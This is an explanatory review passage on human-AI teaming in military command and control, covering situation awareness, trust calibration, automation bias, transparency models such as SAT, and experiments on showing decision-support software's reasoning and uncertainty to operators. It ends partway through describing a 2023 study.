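# Human-AI teaming in military command and control: transparency, explanation, trust and shared mental models

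## What do people and AI systems do together in military command, and what must they understand about each other?

Command and control (C2) is the exercise of authority over military forces. It consists of understanding the situation, deciding what to do, issuing orders and tracking how they are carried out. Commanders and their staffs do this work in command posts, and AI systems now do parts of it with them. Software picks out vehicles in drone video, merges reports from many sensors into one map, proposes plans and steers uncrewed vehicles. Much of it is decision-support software, which informs or recommends a decision that a person then makes. Researchers call this a human-AI team, meaning one or more people and one or more AI systems whose tasks depend on each other and serve a common goal.

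Armed forces want AI systems largely because their sensors produce more data than people can look at. In 2022 an executive of the satellite company Maxar told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites that figure along with a complaint from Drew Cukor, the founding director of the Pentagon's Project Maven, that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. Software removes much of that labour, but a person is still answerable for decisions that rest on work nobody present did or watched. Researchers on transparency, explanation and trust study what that person needs to see and how much seeing it helps.

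### One decision, from sensor to order

Suppose one operator in a command post directs two drones and an uncrewed boat to guard a harbour. *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) put participants in roughly this position. Each played the operator of a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles and worked with a software agent.

A camera on the harbour wall films a small craft that has not identified itself. A computer-vision model finds the craft in the video, draws a box round it and labels it. At this point the AI system is sorting data. The operator confirms or corrects the label, as analysts do with detections in the Maven Smart System, the main US software of this kind.

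Software that sorts information can take over part of a commander's judgement before it gives any advice. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, treat a system that only presents a common picture as descriptive, while granting that it influences what a commander thinks, as any information does. The boundary between description and judgement is less clear than that suggests. Slides on automation from NASA contrast a cockpit display of all nearby aircraft with one that shows only the aircraft likely to be the greatest threat. Both show the pilot what is going on, but the second has already done some of the judging that the pilot would otherwise do.

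The harbour operator now wants a closer look and has to choose a vehicle. The software ranks the three by time to arrive, distance and fuel, and recommends Drone 1, which ranks first. CSIS describes the same kind of comparison for air strikes, where an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or weapons that could reach a target.

Once the operator accepts, the software plots a route and flies the drone, acting within an order that a person gave. How much software does after that click varies widely. Rozouvan (2026), in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, reports that some functions of the company's software can run automatically to the point where a person approves a target and the system connects sensor to weapon. The stakes are lower in the harbour. When the drone arrives, its camera shows the craft, and the operator compares the picture with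 the label.

Strike decisions involve many people. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) reports the sequence described by the journalist Shashank Joshi. A commander asks for options. An intelligence directorate builds a database of possible targets and a list of places that forces must not strike. A specialist matches targets to munitions, a lawyer advises on consequences, planners turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff write the orders for flying units. AI shortens some of these stages, though US policy still requires people to select every target. Someone near the end of the sequence therefore depends on earlier judgements by colleagues and software, and may not be able to see how either reached them.

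The commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose, method and end state, governs the whole sequence. Hepworth and colleagues explain that it allows subordinates to act without waiting for further orders. The harbour commander might want every craft identified before it reaches the main channel, with as little disturbance to fishing boats as possible. A ranking by time, distance and fuel helps to identify craft in time but doesn't account for the disturbance to fishing boats.

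### Awareness and mental models

Researchers disagree about whether software can be a teammate. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman prefers words such as "supertools", because "teammate" may lead users to expect abilities that designers cannot deliver. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review for the Air Force Research Laboratory, uses the word while acknowledging that current systems fall well short of being good teammates. Its committee argues that an AI system, unlike a soldier's map or helmet, can have an interdependent part in the task, and that military teams have long included animals. The committee also stresses that team members need not be equal and that people should remain in charge. Used this way, "teammate" implies little more than interdependence, which makes mutual understanding necessary.

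The most widely used account of what an operator must understand comes from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley. Situation awareness, in Endsley's definition of 1988, has three levels:

- Level 1 is perception. The harbour operator notices the craft, its position and Drone 1's fuel reading.
- Level 2 is comprehension. The operator grasps that the craft is heading for the channel, and that Drone 1 has enough fuel to reach it but little to spare for circling.
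- Level 3 is projection. The operator foresees that fog will cover the channel a few minutes before Drone 1 gets there.

The AI system is part of the situation, so the operator also needs to perceive and comprehend what the software is doing and project what it will do next. The National Academies cite a review by Endsley that found 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance. They also distinguish individual awareness from team awareness. If the weather officer knows about the fog and the operator does not, the team lacks awareness where it needs it, however well informed its other members are.

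A mental model is a person's working understanding of how a system or task behaves, which the person uses to predict it. It is more general than situation awareness and lasts longer. An operator who has learned that the software ranks vehicles by time, distance and fuel can predict most of its recommendations. If the operator wrongly assumes that the ranking also accounts for weather, the error will not show on a clear day. Mental models and situation awareness affect each other. Operators use their mental models to decide where to look and how to interpret a reading, so a faulty model produces faulty awareness even with a good display.

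A shared mental model is the compatible part of team members' understandings of the task, the equipment, their roles and each other. It lets them anticipate each other's needs without asking. A program's counterpart may include stored goals, data about the task and perhaps a model of its user, and these can match or contradict what the operator has in mind. In the harbour they partly contradict it, because the ranking favours the earliest arrival and the operator wants the vehicle that can identify the craft without alarming anybody.

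### Trust and reliance

The National Academies use John Lee and Katrina See's definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of following the system's output. Researchers often measure one and write about the other, which causes problems because people's reliance on a system doesn't always match their trust in it. In Lee and See's framework, self-confidence and workload also affect reliance. An operator who doubts the ranking may still accept it while three other alarms are sounding, and a confident operator may overrule software that performs well enough to be followed. Relying on a mediocre system can even be sensible if it frees attention for something more important.

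Calibrated trust rises and falls with what the system can do in the case at hand. The calibrated harbour operator accepts the ranking readily in clear weather and checks it when fog is about. Misuse means accepting advice that is wrong, and disuse means rejecting advice that is right. With two kinds of advice and two responses, there are four cases:

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
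| Advice is right | Hit | Disuse |
| Advice is wrong | Misuse | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of right advice that the operator accepts, and the correct rejection rate is the share of wrong advice that the operator rejects. A single score for overall accuracy hides the difference between the two rates. Suppose 90 of 100 recommendations are right. An operator who accepts all 100 responds properly in 90 cases, with a hit rate of 100 percent and a correct rejection rate of zero. A second operator who accepts 81 of the 90 right recommendations and rejects 9 of the 10 wrong ones also responds properly in 90 cases, but scores 90 percent on both measures. A commander who fears one disastrous order would much prefer the second operator.

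Calibrated trust does not guarantee good results either. The National Academies note experiments in which it failed to improve joint performance. One reason they give is that knowing when to doubt the software is of little use if the person and the software do well and badly on the same cases. The harbour operator who correctly distrusts the ranking in fog gains nothing if their own choice in fog is no better.

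### Showing and explaining

The term "transparency" is used for two different remedies, which the National Academies distinguish by timing. Display transparency gives the operator a real-time understanding of what the AI system is doing, as part of situation awareness. It covers the system's current action, the reasons for it, its predicted outcome and its level of confidence. For example, a line beside the harbour ranking might read "Drone 1 first, earliest arrival, six minutes, no visibility data." Explanation covers the logic or factors behind an output after the system has produced it. After the shift, the operator might ask why Drone 1 ranked above Drone 2 and get a list of factors and their weights that doesn't include weather.

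Displays and explanations can both include reasons, so the two are distinguished by their timing and purpose. The committee believes that in fast operations people decide mainly from the display and use explanations to correct their mental models for next time. It believes both can inform the decision when a staff has hours to compare courses of action (the candidate plans from which a commander chooses). It also reports a contrary view from some researchers, who expect people under pressure to be too busy to inspect the software at all, so that they must gain the necessary understanding from training and briefings beforehand or from reviews afterwards.

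*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) distinguishes two further senses of "transparency": "seeing through" a system and "seeing into" it. Someone who steers a robot by remote camera wants to see through the equipment, with so little delay and distortion that they stop noticing it. Someone who supervises a recommender wants to see into it, so the designer has to make the automation conspicuous. The harbour operator needs to see through the drone's video feed and into the ranking, possibly on the same screen. Research on human-AI teams nearly always uses the second sense, as does the SAT model, which sorts what a system shows into three levels.

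### Why reliable automation is hard to supervise

None of this would matter if the software were always right. The difficult case is software that is sometimes wrong, but not often enough to make operators watch it closely. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley (2023) restates what Endsley calls the automation conundrum: the more automated and reliable a system is, the less likely its human overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over when they must.

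Suppose the harbour ranking is right every day for two months. The operator stops checking the weather feed because checking has never changed the answer, and a superior who sees spare capacity assigns the operator the harbour radio as well. The operator also gets worse at choosing vehicles unaided. On the foggy morning, the software makes its worst recommendation just when the operator has the poorest picture of the situation. In Endsley's terms, the failure usually begins at level 1. Workshop slides from the National Academies explain that with more automation, people look less at the process it supports and so miss the failure. Christopher Wickens and colleagues called this the lumberjack effect, in which more automation improves performance while all is well but makes it drop further when something breaks.

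People are also poor judges of their own situation awareness. Endsley cites an analysis of 37 studies in which people's ratings of their awareness barely tracked objective measures. In a survey of Tesla drivers, 46 percent believed that the car's autopilot improved their awareness, while 45 percent reported that they had become more complacent. The survey relied on self-reports, and much of the other evidence comes from aviation and older, rule-based automation, so the size of the effect in a command post is uncertain. Learning systems probably make the problem worse. Their logic is hard to inspect, and an update can change their behaviour without the operator noticing, which leaves the operator's mental model out of date.

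The human check also depends on the machine. The National Academies report that when a decision aid is wrong, the people overseeing it become more likely to make the same mistake. They start from its recommendation and look for evidence related to it. This is one form of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of searching for evidence oneself. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes from three cases that a "human in the loop" cannot prevent every accident or error.

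### From the display to the outcome

The argument for transparency is that it lets the supervisor see what the automation is doing, which in turn leads the supervisor to catch its mistakes.

**Information shown → understanding → trust → reliance → outcome**

Designers control only transparency, the first term in this chain, but care mostly about performance, the last. If every step works, the harbour operator reads "no visibility data", understands that the ranking ignores fog, trusts this recommendation less and sends the uncrewed boat instead, and somebody identifies the craft in time. Van de Merwe and colleagues call this hope a potential "free lunch", because transparency would ease the conundrum without reducing the benefits of automation. They also report that earlier reviews found no consistent gain in performance from greater transparency. This is unsurprising, because each step can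 fail independently.

According to the National Academies, transparency helps only when someone is paying attention to the system, and the conundrum is largely a problem of attention. Trust can also change without any gain in understanding. Explanations sometimes raise trust even when they contain no meaningful new information, and a system that uses a profession's vocabulary fluently can seem more credible than its reasoning warrants. Workload and self-confidence also affect whether trust leads to reliance, so an operator may see a warning, believe it and still click "accept" because a radio call needs answering.

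Showing the operator the software's reasoning cannot guarantee the last link, between a good decision and a good result. The operator may fully understand the ranking, doubt it for the right reason and send the right vehicle, but still get a bad result because the harbour's register of friendly vessels is a month old.

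## What should an AI system show its operator?

If the screen had shown the date of the harbour's vessel register, the operator would have known it was a month old. Designers cannot show everything, so they need a way to decide which facts to include. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) proposed the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model for this purpose, and much of the later US Army research has used it. An "agent" here is software or a robot that pursues a goal with some independence.

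### The three levels of the SAT model

Chen and colleagues define transparency as how well an interface lets an operator understand an agent's intent, performance, plans and reasoning. They work out what a display would have to show to support each of Endsley's three levels of situation awareness.

Level 1 covers the agent's current state, its goals and the action it proposes. Much of this can be shown on a map. One prototype control station for uncrewed vehicles drew a possible route as a dashed line, which became solid when the operator confirmed it.

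Level 2 covers the reasoning behind the proposal and the constraints that shaped it, such as terrain, no-fly zones, fuel and risk. A display can show this graphically as well as in text. The designers Kilgore and Voshell suggested drawing the vehicle that would arrive soonest as the largest icon and fading any vehicle that lacked the right equipment. An operator could then see why the software had not chosen the nearest vehicle.

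Level 3 covers the agent's predictions of the plan's consequences and likelihood of success, along with the uncertainty in those predictions. For example, a wide margin around a projected path shows the operator that the vehicle may not follow it closely.

In Endsley's theory each level builds on the one below, since people can't comprehend what they have not perceived. The SAT levels don't depend on one another in this way. Chen and colleagues call them "simply different aspects" of transparency, and suggest that an operator short of time might need only levels 1 and 3, the proposed action and the expected outcome.

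### One recommendation at each level

Suppose it is 14:00 in the harbour and the software recommends Drone 1. The wording and figures below are invented, but they follow the model's definitions.

| SAT level | What the operator sees | What the operator can now answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Goal: identify unknown craft. Plan: send Drone 1, direct route, 4.8 km. Drone 1 ready, fuel 40%." | What is the software proposing, and with which vehicle? |
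| 2 | "Ranked on time, distance and fuel. Drone 1: 6 min. Drone 2: 9 min. Boat: 14 min. Drone 1 round trip uses 12% fuel; 25% held in reserve. Weather not used." | Why Drone 1, and what did the ranking leave out? |
| 3 | "Arrive 14:06. 3 min over craft before return. Chance of identifying craft: 75–90%." | What will happen if I accept, and how likely is it to work? |

Level 1 alone lets the operator catch a wrong goal or a drone due for repair, but judging the ranking requires level 2. One use of level 3 is to save the operator some arithmetic. A drone with 40 percent of its fuel, which needs 12 percent for the trip and 25 percent in reserve, has 3 percent left, enough for three minutes over the craft at 1 percent a minute. Chen and colleagues expect such projections to offset some of the extra work of reading a fuller display.

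The weather feed forecasts the fog for 14:03, but an operator who sees only levels 1 and 3 reads "Arrive 14:06" and "75–90%" and has good reason to accept. The line that should stop them, "Weather not used", is at level 2. Leaving out level 2 for urgent decisions is therefore safe only if the software's prediction already accounts for whatever matters that day, and an operator who cannot see the reasoning cannot check whether it does.

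### The 2018 revision: information in both directions

The original model covers information flowing from the agent to the person. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) reviews three research programmes and then adds information flowing from the person to the agent. The programmes studied a robotic mule that carried supplies for an infantry squad, a convoy adviser called RoboLeader, and a planner for uncrewed vehicles defending a base.

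They argue for the change with a simple example, in which the software reports that its plan satisfies constraints x, y and z. The operator knows from an intelligence report, which the software lacks, that z no longer matters, and tells the software to ignore it. The operator needs a display of the reasoning to learn that z is distorting the plan, and a means of input to do more than accept or reject it. In the harbour, the equivalent is a box where the operator can enter "fog in channel from 14:03" and get a new ranking.

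The revised model therefore lets the operator intervene at every level, by changing the current plan, questioning the reasoning or correcting the prediction. A change at one level alters the others. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues illustrate this with a vehicle that has to visit a tree and then a sign. While it heads for the tree, its predictions leave out the sign. On its way to the sign, it gets stuck in a mud puddle. Its situation no longer matches its prediction, so it replaces its goal with getting out of the mud, which brings new constraints and a new prediction. A display that still showed the original plan would then mislead the operator.

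Under the revision, a display should also show information about the team, including which tasks the software has assigned to itself, to the person and to both. The robotic mule's screen already showed what the software thought the squad was doing, so a soldier could notice a mistake but not correct it, because the researchers had not yet added the controls. For the vehicle planner, they considered a chat box, which they thought would require either extensive operator training or software that could reliably interpret natural language. Language models have since made the second requirement much easier to meet.

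Holder, Huang and colleagues note in *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming* that far fewer studies have examined information passing from users to the AI system than the other way round. They describe one practical use of bi-directional transparency, in software for junior cyber analysts. Its designers first listed the data the AI system would need, the assessments and predictions it would produce and the uncertainty in each, and then worked out how an analyst would have to question those outputs. Most staff officers must justify an AI system's recommendation to others, and Holder and colleagues point out that a system with hidden workings doesn't suit such users, though it may be efficient for some purposes.

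### Lyons's model and coactive design

The SAT model was not the first to include the human side. Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, had done so a year before the first SAT report, with six kinds of information that Lyons calls "models". Four concern the machine:

- The intentional model covers what the robot is for and how it will behave towards people, including whether it can ever override an order.
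- The task model covers its current goal, its progress, its errors and its abilities in the present conditions.
- The analytical model covers how it reaches decisions. An operator who knows that a robot combines satellite images with ground sensors can take over if someone has tampered with the sensors.
- The environment model covers terrain, weather, threats and time limits.

Lyons's example of a rescue drone shows why the task model matters. Hovering over one spot for a long time is normal if the drone is checking a victim for signs of life, but it points to a fault if the drone should be flying back to base. The operator can tell these cases apart only by knowing the drone's goal.

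The remaining two models concern the person. The teamwork model sets out who is responsible for which task and how much autonomy the machine currently has. The human state model contains the machine's estimate of the person's workload, stress or fatigue. For example, a harbour operator with a backlog of alarms might see a message saying that the software has detected the backlog and can take over route planning.

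Lyons doesn't expect the screen to show all of this, since training can teach operators much of a robot's purpose and its methods of analysis. This is sensible for a machine whose methods stay the same, but the National Academies expect training to help less with systems that learn.

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) starts from the work that people and robots do together, whereas the other two models start from the machine. For each part of a task, designers use colours to rate how well one party can do it and how well another could help. A vision model that usually labels boats correctly gets yellow because it is less than perfectly reliable. The operator gets yellow as a helper because they can improve that reliability. From these two ratings, the designer can infer that the operator must see the video as well as the label, and must be able to change the label.

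This analysis yields three requirements, which apply to people and machines alike:

- Observability means that others can see the relevant parts of one's status and of one's knowledge of the team, task and environment.
- Predictability means that others can rely on one's actions when they plan their own.
- Directability means that one can influence what others do and that they can influence oneself.

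Some of this needs no display. If Drone 1 always turns back when its fuel falls to a fixed reserve, an operator who has learned the rule can predict the turn without a message. Johnson and colleagues advise designers to provide only as much of each quality as the joint work needs, since too much information can be as harmful as too little.

The three approaches cover much of the same ground under different names:

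| What the operator needs to know or do | SAT model | Lyons | Coactive design |
|---|---|---|---|
| See the current state, goal and plan | Level 1 | Task model | Observability |
| Understand the reasons | Level 2 | Analytical model | No separate heading |
| Foresee what comes next | Level 3 | No separate heading | Predictability |
| Judge how reliable the system is here | Mainly level 3 | Task and environment models | No separate heading |
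| See what the system has registered about the team | Added in 2018 | Teamwork and human state models | Observability |
| Change what the system does | Added in 2018 | Choice of automation level | Directability |

The SAT entry in the last row needs qualifying because Chen and colleagues recommended in 2014 that operators be able to modify the software's assumptions, although SAT's three levels did not include this.

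The National Academies compiled a longer table of information needs from the research literature, sorted by level of situation awareness. Their committee found that most schemes include the system's current state, and that researchers generally agree on showing its goals, plans and progress. Researchers differ on what else to show. Endsley and Wickens would include which raw data the system has taken into account, so that people can spot its limits and biases. This would have exposed the old vessel register, but a designer who followed only the short definition of SAT level 1 could easily leave it out. Lyons adds environmental constraints, and other researchers add the system's past record. The committee does not settle which of these matter most, and recommends research on which are worth showing in real time.

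### Four places where uncertainty enters

The models differ most in how they handle uncertainty. In the SAT model's definition, uncertainty belongs to level 3, as a property of predictions. The National Academies cite a model by Endsley and Debra Jones in which it enters at four points:

- Data uncertainty comes from missing, old, conflicting or noisy readings, or from an unreliable source. The harbour radar last detected the craft 40 seconds ago.
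- Comprehension uncertainty comes from the algorithms that combine and classify the data. The vision model labels the craft a fishing boat but gives "patrol boat" nearly as high a score.
- Projection uncertainty concerns future events. The craft may turn before 14:06, and the fog may come early.
- Decision uncertainty is the chance that the chosen action will not bring the desired result. Drone 1 may arrive on time in clear air and still film the side of the hull with no name on it.

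A single line reading "Confidence: 80%" does not show which of these is the problem, and the operator would respond differently to each. The operator would request a new radar sweep if the data were old and check the video if the label were doubtful. If the doubt is about where the craft will go, the operator might choose a vehicle that can cover both routes. If it is about the drone's chances of success, the operator might send the boat as well.

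Presenting uncertainty is a separate difficulty. Chen and colleagues reviewed the evidence and called it "anything but clear", but they cautiously recommend ranges over single probabilities, and graphics over numbers when people have to compare uncertainties. People especially misjudge extreme values. A rise from 95 to 99 percent looks slight, but it looks fivefold when expressed as odds (19 to 1 and 99 to 1). In one study of automated air traffic control, marking the noise around an aircraft's speed and heading helped people more than stating the automation's own probability estimate.

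They also advise showing a military user the chance of success rather than the chance of failure, because people take greater risks when a choice is framed in terms of losses. The advice is reasonable, but it implies that no wording is neutral, since "85% chance of success" and "15% chance of failure" mean the same thing and can lead to different orders.

### Why "more transparency" is not one quantity

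Experimenters usually add the SAT levels one at a time, comparing a display that has level 1 with one that has levels 1 and 2, and then with one that has all three. This makes transparency look like an amount that a designer can raise or lower, but the contents of each level vary between studies, and sometimes within one document.

The age of a piece of information could belong to any of the three levels. Chen and colleagues discuss an out-of-date weather report under level 3, as a limit on the system's reliability. The RoboLeader experiments varied the adviser's reasoning and so belonged to level 2. One version of their display read "Dense Fog ahead" and a fuller version read "Dense Fog ahead, 1 hour". The added figure was the age of the report, but Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues concede that it was potentially ambiguous, and a hurried reader could well take it for the time until the convoy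 met the fog. Endsley and Jones count the timeliness of data as uncertainty at level 1. Chen and colleagues list the system's past performance under both level 2 and level 3.

The robotic mule raises similar doubts. Its level 1 display already included the strongest current influence on the robot's reasoning, and its level 2 display added the top "motivator" behind the robot's actions, so both levels seem to give reasons. The researchers showed uncertainty as haloes around the icons for things the robot had perceived. This is uncertainty about data, although it is grouped with predictions in the model.

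Studies of vehicle planning differ too. According to Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, the experiment by Mercado, Rupp and colleagues included uncertainty in level 3, while the follow-up treated it as a separate, fourth step. The first experiment's display used text, the appearance of the vehicles on the map and a pie chart, and the follow-up moved most of the information into a panel of text and sliding bars. A difference between the two sets of results could therefore come from the content or the layout.

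The National Academies concluded that the types of information in transparency studies "vary widely". In the related field of explainable AI, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman find no agreement on what transparency, interpretability, explainability and understandability mean or how they relate.

Defenders of the SAT model can cite Barnes and colleagues, who describe its purpose as defining the type of information that gives an operator insight into an agent's intent, its logic and its likelihood of success. On this reading, each level is a question rather than a point on a measuring scale, and one fact may help to answer several questions. It is therefore consistent for fuel to appear at level 1 as a gauge reading and at level 2 as a reason for choosing one vehicle over another. Moving uncertainty into its own condition then looks like a refinement, because the first study had combined it with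 prediction and researchers could now test it separately. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues add that by examining individual elements of the mule's display they can specify which information helps most.

The reply is convincing about design but less so about the experiments. A designer who goes through the three questions for the harbour ranking will probably notice that the software ignores weather, whichever level the warning falls under. In the experiments, each step up adds both a new kind of information and more information, often several items at once, so a better score at the top step can't be traced to a particular icon or line of text. The 2014 report suggests showing levels 1 and 3 without level 2 for urgent decisions, but none of the experiments that Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues describe tested that combination. A reader who doesn't know what was on the screen can learn little from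 a result such as "level 3 helped".

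## Does showing the system's reasoning lead to better decisions?

Most experiments on this question give participants the same choice. Software recommends one of two plans for a group of uncrewed vehicles, and the participant accepts the recommendation or picks the other plan. The experimenters know which plan is better, so they can count how often participants accept right advice and reject wrong advice. They then compare these counts across displays that reveal different information.

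### Adding reasoning, then uncertainty

Each participant in Mercado and colleagues' experiment completed eight missions with each of three displays. On three of every eight missions, outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report, made the agent's preferred plan wrong. According to Barnes and colleagues, alerts gave participants the information that favoured one plan or the other. A participant could therefore catch a mistake by reading the alert and noticing that the agent's reasoning did not account for it.

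Adding the agent's reasoning to the basic display raised correct acceptance by 11 percent and correct rejection by 12 percent. The third display added predictions and uncertainty, and raised correct acceptance by another 2 percent and correct rejection by another 14 percent. In a passage that the National Academies quote, Mercado and colleagues attribute this further improvement to the uncertainty information and treat only the 14 percent as a real increase. The information added in the third display helped people catch bad plans but made little difference to how they handled good ones, and they took no longer to decide.

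These results are encouraging, but they rest on few missions. Each participant saw only three wrong recommendations per display, so one lucky guess could raise that person's correct rejection rate by about 33 percentage points. Averaging over participants reduces this noise somewhat. The agent's mistakes were also relatively easy to catch, because an alert on the same screen showed the information the agent lacked.

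*The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) used a similar task, in which participants defended a base with a mixed team of vehicles. One display showed only a map with the vehicles and proposed routes, a second added the agent's reasoning, and a third also added the uncertainties in the plans. Participants again made better decisions with the fuller displays, but this time they were slower, probably because they had more to read. Barnes and colleagues describe a 2016 report on the follow-up work, in which uncertainty information had its clearest benefit in correct rejections.

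The US Army experiments suggest that transparency helps people accept good advice and reject bad advice. Later work in Australia, with many more missions per person, has mostly confirmed the first effect.

### Sensitivity and bias

A person can accept more correct advice either by getting better at telling right from wrong or by agreeing more often with everything. Researchers can separate the two using signal detection theory. It assumes that each recommendation gives the operator an impression of how sound it is. Right recommendations look sounder on average, but some wrong ones look sounder than some right ones. The operator accepts any recommendation that looks sounder than some personal threshold.

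Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impression of right advice and the average impression of wrong advice, in standard deviations. Bias, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those two averages. A negative c means that the operator leans towards accepting. Researchers calculate both from the hit rate and the false alarm rate, which is the share of wrong advice that the operator accepts (one minus the correct rejection rate):

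d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is about 0.84 and z(0.90) is about 1.28.

Suppose the harbour software makes 100 recommendations, of which 75 are right. With a basic display, operators accept 80 percent of the right ones and reject half of the wrong ones. When the display also shows the software's reasoning, they accept 90 percent of the right ones and still reject half of the wrong ones. The figures are invented, and the table includes half recommendations because its counts are averages over many operators.

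| | Basic display | Reasoning shown |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted, of 75 | 60 | 67.5 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted, of 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Decisions that are correct | 72.5% | 80% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.84 | 1.28 |
| Bias (c) | −0.42 | −0.64 |

Accuracy and sensitivity have both improved, so a summary of the experiment could fairly report that transparency led to better decisions, even though the operators accept as many wrong recommendations as before.

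Bias grew because right advice now looks sounder to the operators than it did, which moves the midpoint from which bias is measured, while their threshold stays where it was relative to wrong advice. The false alarm rate is unchanged, so they accept wrong advice no more often than before. In effect, they have used the whole improvement in judgement to accept more good plans. With the new sensitivity and the old bias of −0.42, they would have accepted about 86 percent of the right recommendations and rejected 59 percent of the wrong ones. Overall accuracy would have been about a percentage point lower, but about 10 wrong plans would have got through instead of 12.5.

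Whether operators should lean towards agreement depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If three-quarters of the advice is right and both kinds of error are equally harmful, an operator who wants to be correct as often as possible should lean towards accepting. The standard formula for the best value of c in that case is the natural logarithm of the ratio of wrong to right advice, divided by d′. That gives −0.86 here, so even the operators with the fuller display lean too little. Operators should instead lean towards rejecting if accepting a wrong plan does more than three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which could easily be the case when the plan is a strike.

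### Two hundred missions with an adviser that errs

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) report experimental results that look much like the invented ones. They asked 131 undergraduates to complete 200 missions each, 100 with a basic display and 100 with a fuller one. On each mission, the student had up to 25 seconds to choose between two vehicles based on travel time, fuel use and how easily an outsider could discover the vehicle. The importance of these factors varied between missions. Symbols on a map marked conditions such as rain, which affected only vehicles whose path crossed them.

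A program called the Recommender suggested one of the two vehicles and was right 75 percent of the time. When it was wrong, it had overlooked a condition on a vehicle's path, miscalculated a condition's effect, or both. The basic display showed only how much weight the program gave each quality. The fuller display added bar graphs showing each vehicle's calculated score, the conditions included, and how much each condition had raised or lowered the score. If the Recommender had missed the rain, the graph had no rain symbol. Some correct recommendations also contained harmless errors, so that students couldn't simply reject the advice whenever they spotted a mistake.

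| | Basic display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Correct rejection rate | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| Bias (c) | −0.25 | −0.39 |

The last two rows average each student's own score, so they do not follow exactly from the first two. In a block of 100 missions, a student rejected about 7 correct recommendations with the fuller display, down from about 10. The number of wrong recommendations accepted stayed at about 7. Students also made correct decisions about a second sooner.

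The correct rejection rate didn't change, perhaps because catching an error took more work than agreeing with the system. The screen showed everything a student needed, but to find a missing rain symbol, the student had to look at the map, work out which conditions mattered and compare them with the graph. A student could agree after looking only at the graph, where a green border marked the better vehicle on each quality, sometimes wrongly. The graph was just as easy to follow when its sums were wrong. This explanation fits the results, but it is inferred from the design, since nobody tracked where the students looked.

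The gain looks more modest when compared with unaided decisions. On 20 practice missions without advice, the students chose the right vehicle about 83 percent of the time, better than the Recommender's own 75 percent. Combining the hit and correct rejection rates gives an overall accuracy of about 82 or 83 percent with the basic display and 86 or 87 percent with the fuller one. So advice with little reasoning left accuracy roughly unchanged, while advice with full reasoning added perhaps four points. The practice missions were few and came first, when the students knew the task least, so the true benefit of the advice may be smaller still.

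Two related experiments tested the same kind of display under strain. In *Do concurrent task demands impact the benefit of automation transparency?* (2023), Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft gave participants other work to do at the same time. Sensitivity again rose with transparency, mainly through a better hit rate. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?* (2024), Tatasciore and Loft compared 25-second missions with 12-second missions. Participants used the advice less accurately when they had less time, although the fuller display helped them in general. Neither experiment found that the fuller display protected participants from the effect of the added strain, whether extra tasks or time pressure, and a command post under attack faces both at once.

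### Labels for confidence

The 2024 experiment also tested a much simpler form of transparency. For about half of the students, the Recommender labelled each piece of advice "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". Highly confident advice was right 90 percent of the time and somewhat confident advice 60 percent, and the students learned these figures in training.

Overall, the labels had no effect on accuracy or speed. Students who saw them had a hit rate of 0.89 and a correct rejection rate of 0.72, compared with 0.88 and 0.73 for students who did not. The labels were no more useful with the fuller display.

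The students did respond to the confidence labels. They took longer and rejected more advice, both right and wrong, when the label read "somewhat confident", and accepted more of both when it read "highly confident". The labels changed how readily they accepted advice without making them better at telling good recommendations from bad ones, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Students accepted 36 percent of the wrong recommendations labelled "highly confident", compared with 26 percent of those labelled "somewhat confident". An operator is therefore most at risk when software reports high confidence in a wrong recommendation because it lacks the fact that would have lowered that confidence.

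Confidence information did help in an older experiment. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave pilots advice on in-flight icing, with a continually updated graph of the system's confidence. These pilots followed wrong advice less often than pilots who knew only the system's general reliability. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft point to a design difference that probably explains much of the difference in results. In the pilots' experiment, low-confidence advice was right only 25 percent of the time, so a pilot could do well by rejecting all of it, and some reported doing so. In the vehicle experiment, low-confidence advice was still right more often than not, so rejecting all of it would have failed. Confidence labels seem to help most when low-confidence advice is probably wrong, which would be unusual in a useful system.

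### More agreement than scrutiny

The Recommender in the 2024 experiment erred often enough to keep people alert. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) varied how often the software erred. Each of the 193 participants used a program that was reliable on either 65 or 90 percent of missions. Half saw the program's calculated scores, and the other half also saw how it had arrived at them. Accepting correct advice counted as a hit only if the participant also judged correctly whether the program's information was accurate.

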